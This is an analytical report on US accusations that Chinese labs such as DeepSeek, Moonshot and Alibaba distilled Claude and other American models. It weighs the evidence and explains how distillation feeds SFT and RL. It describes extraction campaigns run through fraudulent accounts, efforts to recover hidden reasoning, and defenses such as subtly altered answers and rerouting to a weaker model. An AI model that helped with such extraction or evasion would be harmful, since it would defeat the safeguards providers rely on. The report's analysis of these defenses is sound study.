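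In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba's Qwen lab of running a distillation campaign against Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). SCSP reports that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the 45-day total is more than Anthropic had attributed to the other three labs together.

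### The wider accusations of September

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies named all five labs and a sixth, StepFun, in a joint advisory. Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It accuses seven labs of distillation, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi, according to CyberScoop.

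Anthropic's new totals were far larger than its old ones. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) puts them at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these, about three-quarters, between May and July. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two Alibaba figures would count some exchanges twice.

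Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over those three months, two and a half times the rate in the June letter. According to CyberScoop, it peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba may have greatly increased its use of Claude after Anthropic exposed it, or Anthropic may have got better at recognising Alibaba's traffic.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. This was the headline in China, where Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that Anthropic also accused Xiaomi of misusing customers' data. If the accusation is true, the number of exchanges is an even less reliable measure of the number of training examples, because a forwarded request may give the lab an answer to sell to the customer as well as an example to train on. Real requests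 are also valuable to a lab because they show what people want from a model, which is hard to invent.

OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September of distilling its reasoning models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but "did not offer hard evidence for the claim". Some support has come from outside the American companies, in a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions. According to The Stack, the paper suggests that Moonshot's Kimi models and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may have drawn on American models' hidden reasoning.

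### The agencies' advisory

The advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI is the broadest of these accusations and is unusually specific. For each company, the agencies list the American models it used and the skills it was trying to copy. Some entries are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 American models came out after that. Those later models could only have helped train later versions, so the table shows the first update of V3 or R1 that followed each one.

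| American model | Released | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
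| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

Taking "V3" and "R1" to include their updates solves part of the problem, but the agencies can't mean this throughout, because they describe R1 as "released in early 2025". It also doesn't fix the dates, since Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, when the distillation had supposedly ended. Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as V3.2-Exp, so the first model in the series it could have helped train was V3.2, two months later. Either the period or the list is wrong, perhaps because someone combined the findings of several investigations under one heading.

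These errors weaken the agencies' best-known claim, although they do not clear DeepSeek. The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024, when hardly any of the listed models existed except GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek may have used those heavily, but most of the list is irrelevant to what V3 cost. The distilled data also need not have been expensive. Even at a dollar each (an invented and probably high price), the 150,000 Claude exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost less than 3% of $5.6 million.

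The entries for other companies have similar faults. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a month after M2 came out, so they must mean a later version of M2. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone train on its answers. The agencies also say that MiniMax's engineers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and check software. This presumably falls under Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but it isn't distillation.

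The agencies claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although observers dispute whether it had time to do so. Anthropic says that one of the distillation cases in its September report involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, which fits that claim.

The DeepSeek entry gives little indication of how the agencies know this. Its only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report. Some of the skills on the list, such as "creative and occupational writing optimization", sound more like the names of a lab's internal projects than categories an American company would find in its logs. That could mean the agencies have seen material from inside DeepSeek, but this is a guess.

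The claim that matters most for the five labs is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which the NSA, CISA and FBI say "indicate that distillation is not a supplement" to the companies' model development "but the critical core of it". The scale of a campaign shows how much a lab collected, not how much its models depend on the material. A lab with cheap access might collect millions of answers for a modest gain. By Anthropic's February count, MiniMax had made nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet by summer MiniMax's best model was far behind Moonshot's.

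The skills the agencies list (fine-tuning, RL, writing, agent tasks and software engineering) also belong almost entirely to post-training. If the list is right, it would support a claim that distillation was central to that stage. It has little bearing on pre-training, model design or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.

Anthropic has more reason than most to stress distillation, but in February it claimed only that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It was arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China, in response to people who took the labs' progress as proof that such controls don't work.

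### Denials and Chinese criticism

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. The foreign ministry called the White House memo's description "slander", according to 4o4-ai, which cites Ars Technica. In September the commerce ministry said the American accusation had no basis in fact or law, Caixin reports. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the joint advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

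The companies have said much less than the officials. None of the six in the advisory responded to requests for comment, The Next Web reports, and Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it covered the June letter. Their silence is weak evidence, because a company that faces possible sanctions has good reason not to discuss its training data, whether or not it distilled anything. But the officials' denials are general and do not explain the accounts, metadata or traffic patterns that Anthropic describes.

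Other Chinese critics mostly argue about what the accusations mean. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who says that distillation is common in the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Fudan University makes the fullest case, in three main parts.

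Fudan University first accuses the Americans of double standards. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early chatbots, learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, and few people called that theft. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Fudan also points to Cursor, an American coding tool whose Composer 2 model turned out to be a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to build on, so Cursor's offence was failing to mention where its model came from. Alpaca is a better comparison, although it was an academic project and far smaller. None of these cases bears on whether the Chinese labs distilled Claude.

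The second part is that distillation cannot supply a model's architecture or efficiency, areas where Chinese labs have done much of their original work. This is right about architecture, but it doesn't answer the accusation, since a lab with its own designs can still fine-tune on Claude's answers.

The third part concerns motives. American companies spend billions of dollars on training, and cheap imitation lowers the return on that money. Fudan University argues that they therefore want government protection, and that officials help by using "theft" for conduct whose legal status no court has settled. The companies do have that interest, and the word does treat an open legal question as settled. However, they would have the same financial reason to complain if the distillation were real, so their motive doesn't show that their complaints are false.

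Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), a commentary whose title calls the founders of Chinese AI companies politically foolish, makes a more useful criticism. It says Anthropic uses the phrase "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract, opening accounts under false names, and secretly passing on customers' requests. Each needs its own evidence, and a lab could be guilty of one and not the others. The commentary does not deny that labs distil, and it warns Chinese companies that a total ban on distillation would cut them off from a way of catching up.

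### What the longer list changes

In February, Anthropic had not accused Alibaba or Zhipu of distillation, and both had models near those of the accused labs. Anyone who doubted that distillation mattered could cite these two as evidence that a Chinese lab could do as well without it. By September, none of the five labs could serve as such a comparison.

This makes a shared American source more plausible than it was in February, and so weakens premise 3. It doesn't show that the labs needed that source, because several had built strong models before the earliest date anyone has given for their distillation.

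| Lab | Earliest dated accusation | An earlier model from the same lab |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 |
| Moonshot | Mid-2025 | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | MiniMax-M1, June 2025 |
| Zhipu | 2026 | GLM-4.6, September 2025 |

Alibaba is the clearest case, since its July 2025 model was the best in China and only 3.3 months behind the frontier on the ECI. Zhipu's history suggests the opposite. It went from almost ten months behind with GLM-5 in February 2026 to less than five with GLM-5.1 in April, within the period covered by Anthropic's September report. The dates in the table may be too late, since companies notice only some distillation and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the six firms as a group have been doing it since at least late 2024. The list may also have grown partly because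 detection improved, since Anthropic said in February that it had built new tools to recognise distillation.

The list had only three labs, all of them independent. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, suggested in June 2026 that this was because independent labs have no parent company's data to use and so need distillation more than in-house labs do. He acknowledged that in-house labs might distil too, but said Anthropic had not caught any. The letter about Alibaba became public that month.

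Xu named five independent labs and four in-house ones. By September, American companies or agencies had accused all five independent labs and at least two of the in-house ones, Alibaba and Xiaomi, of distilling American models. So his distinction doesn't predict very well which labs distil, and it doesn't predict at all how much they distil, because Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had ever measured.

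Xu's claim about need is harder to test. Alibaba has far more money than the independent labs and makes many more models, so it might send Claude more requests while depending on the answers less. Only a long interruption of access would show which labs suffer most. Need also depends on the kind of data. Anthropic says that Alibaba was after software engineering and long agent tasks, and online shopping records are not much help with those. But the NSA, CISA and FBI also say that Alibaba distilled American models to improve customer-service conversations. Alibaba runs some of the world's largest shopping sites, so its lab should be at least as able as any other to get that kind of data from its parent company.

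ByteDance, another of Xu's in-house labs, may have avoided distillation for a different reason. The commentator on Huxiu says that ByteDance forbade it because the company had learned from the long American campaign against TikTok how a commercial dispute can become a national-security one. If so, ByteDance held back more out of fear of American retaliation than because of its own supply of data, though some teams may not have obeyed the ban.

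## How much capability distillation can supply

The accusations give some idea of how much text Chinese labs collected from American models. The capability the labs gained from that text depends on where in training they used it and how much work they did afterwards.

### Where another model's outputs enter training

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a student model learns from all the probabilities its teacher assigns, not just from the teacher's finished text. If the teacher gives token *v* a probability of *q(v)* and the student gives it *p(v)*, training reduces

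−Σ q(v) × log p(v)

added up over every token that could come next. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 60%, "so" 30% and "thus" 10%. The student learns from all three numbers at once. A lab that queries Claude sees only the word Claude picked. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for the original method to work. The lab has to train on the text itself, with the ordinary −log *p* penalty, and gets less information from each token.

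The lab can use this text in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the model learns from a smaller amount of carefully chosen material, such as worked solutions. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, sees little point in separating the two, since the model learns by predicting the next token in both. He thinks distillation matters most here because it gives a model its first habits of reasoning. The lab needs the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers, but American companies hide most of that reasoning, so labs look for ways to extract it.

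A lab may also use a model to prepare data, by having it rewrite, sort or check text the lab already owns. This uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. Interconnects describes most distillation as being of this fairly harmless kind, and many different models can do this task.

Finally, a teacher can grade the student's attempts during RL, as Anthropic says Claude did for DeepSeek. Lambert doubts this helped much. Model graders are unreliable, the best models are too expensive to use on that scale, and 150,000 exchanges are enough for a small experiment but not a large training run.

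### Why RL needs the model's own attempts

RL changes a model according to how well its own answers turn out. For an attempt *y* with advantage *A*, the training program moves the parameters in proportion to

A × ∇ log p(y)

where *p(y)* is the probability that the model would write *y*, and ∇ log *p(y)* is the direction that raises this probability fastest. The method works because the attempts are a fair sample of what the model does. If they come from another model, which writes *y* with probability *q(y)*, the program has to multiply each one by *p(y)* / *q(y)* to correct for the difference.

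This correction is useless for long answers. Suppose the student gives each token of Claude's answer 1% less probability than Claude did. Over 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the answer gets almost no weight. GRPO and GSPO can correct for the small differences between two recent versions of one model, but Claude is a different model, and Anthropic doesn't disclose *q*.

To stop repeating a particular mistake in its proofs, a model needs to attempt those proofs itself and be trained on the failures. Claude's attempts fail in other places or not at all, so they don't correct that mistake. Generating attempts takes up most of the computing power in RL, and a lab that uses distillation still needs that computing power.

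Distillation can, however, help RL get started. If a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of including a success, so the model almost never learns anything. If SFT on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in ten (both rates are hypothetical), that chance rises to about 81%. A fairly small amount of distilled text can therefore make a large difference at the start of RL.

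A lab without a teacher can sample many more attempts, keep the few correct ones, fine-tune the model on them and repeat. Beren Millidge, the Zyphra researcher who thinks Chinese experts could replace distilled data, says this works but wastes computing power. In the example, the lab would need 1,000 attempts per correct answer instead of ten. He also says getting a first success is rarely what holds RL back. The harder problems are building varied environments, stopping models from cheating the scoring program, and handling scoring errors. Claude's answers don't directly solve these problems, although a lab can ask Claude to help write the code.

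### What experiments have measured

The best public measurements come from January 2025, when DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, another Chinese lab. DeepSeek fine-tuned the Qwen models on R1's answers without also training them with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME (a mathematics competition), MATH (easier mathematics problems), and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

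| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within eight points of R1 on both mathematics tests, so fine-tuning alone can pass on much of what a teacher learned through RL. The smallest student did well on MATH but scored only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would average 25%. Small models apparently have trouble absorbing a teacher's broader knowledge, though this matters less for a model as large as Kimi K3.

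The table shows how the results depend on the student's size, but not how much the students gained from R1. To estimate the gain, Epoch AI compared the distilled models with models that reach the same scores through more pre-training. Without distillation, matching the GPQA scores took several times as much pre-training compute, and matching the MATH scores took hundreds of times as much or more. The gap between these estimates suggests that any single benchmark is a poor guide to how much distillation adds.

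Broader evidence points to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped build, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on about six times fewer tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse, though, on tests that require a lot of factual recall.

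From this evidence, Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If, for illustration, distillation cut those labs' needs by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would effectively shrink to a little over threefold, and they would have to make up the rest in other ways or stay behind.

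Epoch AI's estimate is rough because it combines savings in tokens, parameters and computing power, which are not interchangeable. None of the experiments compared a Chinese flagship model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them.

### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert used Anthropic's February figures to estimate how much text Moonshot and MiniMax had collected. Together they had 16.4 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, that comes to

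16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

Lambert rounds this to 150–400 billion tokens. MiniMax's share would be 130–325 billion and Moonshot's 34–85 billion. Olmo 3's SFT dataset had about 20 billion tokens, so the two labs may have collected eight to 20 times as much. Lambert thinks that amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5–3.8 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on V4. But Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1, so a small set of exchanges can be useful if a lab picks its questions well.

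By the same arithmetic, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about 10–25% of what Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. No lab needs that much data for SFT. Alibaba may have discarded most of it, used it in mid-training, or had Claude process other data. Or the exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed.

Adding up the tokens in every exchange can also count the same text more than once. An agent usually sends the whole history of a task back to the model at every step. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the model handles 500 tokens at the first step and 25,000 at the last, for a total of 637,500. The 50 exchanges average 12,750 tokens, well within Lambert's range, but the task contains only 25,000 tokens of distinct text. If all 16.4 million exchanges were like this, the labs would have collected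 about eight billion distinct tokens, less than half the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset.

Even an accurate count would not show how much a lab learned. Researchers have often found that training on a teacher's answers makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert says that the teams working on Olmo and OpenThoughts (an open collection of reasoning examples) had great difficulty switching to the strongest available models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better.

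### Whether distillation is decisive

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim for distillation. They call it the core of the companies' development and say it leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower training costs, but they don't say how much shorter or lower. Other critics of the Chinese labs are more cautious. The White House memo of April 2026 said that foreign actors cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

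In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Ben Thompson says he thinks distillation gives the labs a big advantage but doesn't account for all of their success. He thinks the advantage has grown over the past year because labs can use American models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch.

Lambert wrote his post partly to rebut this. He says Chinese labs aren't using the strongest American models as teachers during RL, and that distillation is becoming less important as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance. The Qwen2.5 experiment partly supports Thompson, since the student models benefited from R1's RL without undergoing any themselves. But they still performed worse than R1, and Lambert says a lab has an enormous amount of work to do after the first SFT to produce a model like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

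Thompson quotes a more careful argument by Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler. They accept that Chinese labs have excellent researchers and strong pre-trained models, but think distillation shortens the last and most expensive stretch, from a good base model to a near-frontier one. American developers of open models have to obey the terms of service, so they can't take this shortcut, and their models are worse.

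The comparison with American open-model developers is useful because they can read the same papers as Chinese labs and buy better chips. But they differ from Chinese labs in funding, staff and how much they concentrate on one model. Meta's and xAI's models scored below Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the ECI even though both companies have far more money than Moonshot, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to terms of service.

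Fedasiuk wants the United States to punish Chinese labs for fraud, but he thinks distillation explains less of their performance than many people in Washington would like to believe. He points to R1's efficiency, which he says came mainly from a change in RL, and to Moonshot's work on getting many agents to cooperate. He says stopping distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. Millidge has very different aims but takes a similar position.

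Millidge and Lambert both know how developers train models, but neither is neutral. Millidge's company distils other companies' models, and Lambert has long promoted open ones. Their best argument is that RL needs the model's own attempts, and that the five labs publish good evidence that they can do RL themselves. This shows that distillation is not sufficient, but not how far a lab would get without it, since SFT might save a lot of time even if it contributes little to the final model's capabilities.

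Lambert thinks distillation helps most in a field where a lab is only starting, such as difficult physics, where American models were far ahead. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro gained only two points on a hard physics test over three months when Claude Fable 5 was available. Either Moonshot didn't collect many of its physics answers or they didn't help much.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after K3's release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to collect answers from American models while evading detection.

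Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a Guinness record, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia's dates leave out Fable 5's first release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals |
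| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access worldwide |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 confirms the June date. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check who its users were. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which was generally available for only about 18 of those days, three in June and 15 in July.

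Eighteen days is enough to collect answers and fine-tune on them. Anthropic reports nearly three million exchanges on Alibaba's busiest day. At that rate, a lab could gather 20 billion tokens in a day if each exchange had 10,000 tokens. Training K3, with its 104 billion active parameters, on that much text would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations. A cluster of 2,048 chips could do this in a little over four hours, assuming each chip managed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The tokens would cost about $600,000 at the $30 per million that OpenAI charges for GPT-5.6 Sol's output.

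That is not enough time to build K3. Moonshot had tested K3's mix of attention layers in October 2025, and it must have finished most of the pre-training before Fable 5 was public. Large-scale RL also takes time, and it usually comes after SFT. Fable 5's answers could have improved K3 in a late round of fine-tuning, but they can't account for most of its ability. Xia's joke therefore responds to a claim Kratsios did not need to make.

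Observers disagree about whether even this late contribution happened. thezvi thinks K3's distilled material probably came largely from Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The dates make Lambert's view more likely, though a small effect is still possible. Anthropic had also tried to prevent such distillation by having Fable 5 automatically pass certain distillation requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some of the output Moonshot collected as Fable 5's may therefore have come from Opus 4.8.

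Moonshot had much longer to learn from older Claude models, which may also have been better teachers. The case that K3 benefited from Claude is therefore much stronger than the case that it benefited from Fable 5.

K3's overall score shows no sign of a sudden boost. thezvi notes that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, even though K3 was much larger than earlier Kimi models. But if Moonshot had been distilling Claude since 2025, the trend would already include the benefit. thezvi also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier, and thinks its post-training was closer. Distillation would produce that pattern, since it mostly helps post-training, but so would good RL.

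Other researchers pointed to the lack of public evidence for the accusation and to K3's own technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Lambert wrote soon after the release that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". The innovations are good evidence of Moonshot's skill but don't rule out distillation.

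### When a model calls itself Claude

*Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, a personal blog post by ignacyr, reports that K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time. The result of such a test can depend heavily on how the tester words the question and whether the model has been told what to call itself.

Even an accurate figure would be weak evidence, because a model can pick up the name from AI-written text on the web or from another Chinese model's answers. Users have reported Claude calling itself ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and few people take that as proof that Anthropic distilled either model.

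A careful lab could also replace "Claude" with "Kimi" throughout its training data, so "Claude" is most likely to remain where a lab was careless or didn't know the name was there. A model that always gives its own name may have learned just as much from Claude as one that sometimes calls itself Claude.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of models fine-tuned on Claude's answers sometimes call themselves Claude, as do 40% of models whose training data included such text only from the web. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so seeing a model call itself Claude would move someone from even odds to 2 to 1 that it was fine-tuned on Claude's answers. Lambert gives this evidence more weight. He thinks Chinese models say they are Claude because labs trained them on its reasoning, but he doubts that this training accounts for much of their performance.

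The name "Claude" is even less useful for deciding whether Moonshot used Fable 5, because China-US Focus had discussed a Kimi model calling itself Claude by May 2026, before Fable 5 was released.

A pattern of weaknesses would be more informative. thezvi mentions a hypothesis that K3 is worse at hacking than its programming ability would suggest because Fable 5 refuses hacking tasks, so its outputs couldn't be used to train K3 on them. This would be evidence that K3 was distilled from Fable 5, but other American models refuse many of the same tasks, and Moonshot may just have trained K3 less on hacking. Test results also conflict on whether K3 is weak at hacking, since one private security benchmark put it at about the level of GPT-5.5.

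### Chinese models as teachers

Millidge says in passing that Chinese labs distil each other's models as well as American ones. DeepSeek's Qwen experiment is a documented and entirely open example. Elsewhere the practice is hard to measure, because a lab can download an open-weight model and run it privately, leaving no logs with the developer.

Open-weight models also make better teachers in one respect, because anyone who has the weights can read the full probabilities that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold. Hinton's original method therefore works, at least if the teacher and student split text into the same tokens. The teacher can also assign probabilities to the student's own attempts, as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's specialist models do when the labs merge them into one model. Distillation then has the main benefit of RL, which is that the model learns from its own mistakes.

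Western developers also use Chinese models as teachers. Thompson says that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, relied on Chinese models to start RL on its open-weight model. According to Fedasiuk, even the leading American labs distil Chinese open-weight models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models. When China's commerce ministry denied the accusation against Moonshot, it called distillation common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. However, using an open model with permission is different from getting around a ban.

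Thompson describes American open-model developers as distilling the distillation. If a Chinese model learned from Claude, an American company can lawfully acquire some of Claude's abilities by distilling the Chinese model, without violating Anthropic's terms. Chinese labs can also distill that model, so all of them could gain abilities from the same American source even if only one or two collected data from it directly, which weakens premise 3.

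### What a cut-off would reveal

Cutting Chinese labs off from American models would test these claims better than counting exchanges. If the labs' development depends mainly on distillation, their progress should slow sharply, and the labs that relied on it most should fall behind first. If Millidge is right, the labs would spend more on human experts and computing power and continue RL much as before.

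The effects of a cut-off would probably take months to appear. Labs could keep using answers they had already saved, and Chinese open-weight models could replace American ones as teachers for most existing skills. The effects would therefore be clearest in skills that American models acquired after the cut-off. If Chinese labs went from usually matching a new skill in five months to taking ten, while still improving at older skills, distillation had probably been saving them time at the start of each new field.

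Tighter chip controls could slow the labs at the same time, so the test would also need a comparison, such as ByteDance, which reportedly forbids distillation. If ByteDance kept pace with the frontier while the five labs slowed, the likely cause would be losing the American models' answers. If ByteDance slowed just as much, a chip shortage would be more plausible.

Fable 5's suspension in June did not provide such a test, because it lasted less than three weeks and other Claude models stayed available. A lasting cut-off would be hard to arrange. Labs can go through resellers, and according to Interconnects, any leading company is unlikely to stop selling access to its models. Epoch AI notes that American companies could instead reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, which would cut off the newest teacher models while leaving other models on sale.

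American companies could also run a smaller experiment themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A company could give suspected accounts a harmless but unusual way of solving a certain kind of problem. If the suspected lab's next open-weight model solved it the same way, that would be much better evidence of distillation than the model's name. Comparing the model's skill on those problems with its skill on similar problems whose answers the company had not altered would also give a rough idea of how much the lab's training depended on the company's answers.

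## Shared universities and staff movement

Training on Claude's answers can help a model write better code, but it doesn't teach the model's developers to keep a training run going on thousands of chips. People learn that on the job and take it with them when they leave. The five labs recruit from many of the same Chinese universities and sometimes from one another, so they share a source of skill that requires neither distillation nor theft.

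### Where the founders trained

The closest tie is between Zhipu and Moonshot. Tang Jie, who led the Tsinghua research group behind Zhipu, taught Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, when Yang was an undergraduate there. Yang then earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2021 they and five others wrote the paper that introduced GLM, so Yang had helped develop the ideas behind Zhipu's early models before he founded Moonshot. His co-founders, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, also studied at Tsinghua.

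The other labs' ties are looser. Yan Junjie, who led the group that left SenseTime to start MiniMax, has a doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and did postdoctoral research at Tsinghua. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Lin Junyang, the Qwen team's technical lead until he left in 2026, studied at Peking University.

At most of the labs White visited, some researchers had returned to China with graduate degrees from the United States or Britain, and the others had studied only in China. The researchers White met were about 25 years old on average, so few of them can have worked for long at an American lab.

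### The careers of DeepSeek's authors

The most detailed study of such careers is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Zegart and Johnston (2025). They looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records the institutions authors give on their publications, and found affiliations for 201. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update that added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

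| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Affiliated only with Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever affiliated with an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of DeepSeek's authors thus appear to have made their whole careers in China. Their universities also varied. In the 2025 data, 53 authors had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its many institutes, 21 to Peking University and only 16 to Tsinghua, the university that links Zhipu and Moonshot.

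Of the 49 authors with American ties, 31 had them for only one year. The American institutions that Zegart and Johnston list are mostly universities. They include Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. This is some evidence that DeepSeek did not rely on people from the leading American labs, though OpenAlex would miss anyone who worked at one without publishing.

The figures for individual careers are less reliable than the totals suggest, because many Chinese researchers share a name and OpenAlex can merge them into one person. The supposed former employers include Pfizer, Amgen and a children's hospital in Boston. The average author has 61 publications, which is a lot for a young team. The study also counts Ruiqi Ge, Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang among those who went to the United States and stayed. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) marks authors who have left the company,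 and none of these three is marked.

Mistakenly merging two people's records tends to add foreign institutions, so the share of authors with purely Chinese careers is probably too low. Missing foreign degrees would raise that share, since a student who took a master's abroad without publishing leaves no record there. The authors also include support staff. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

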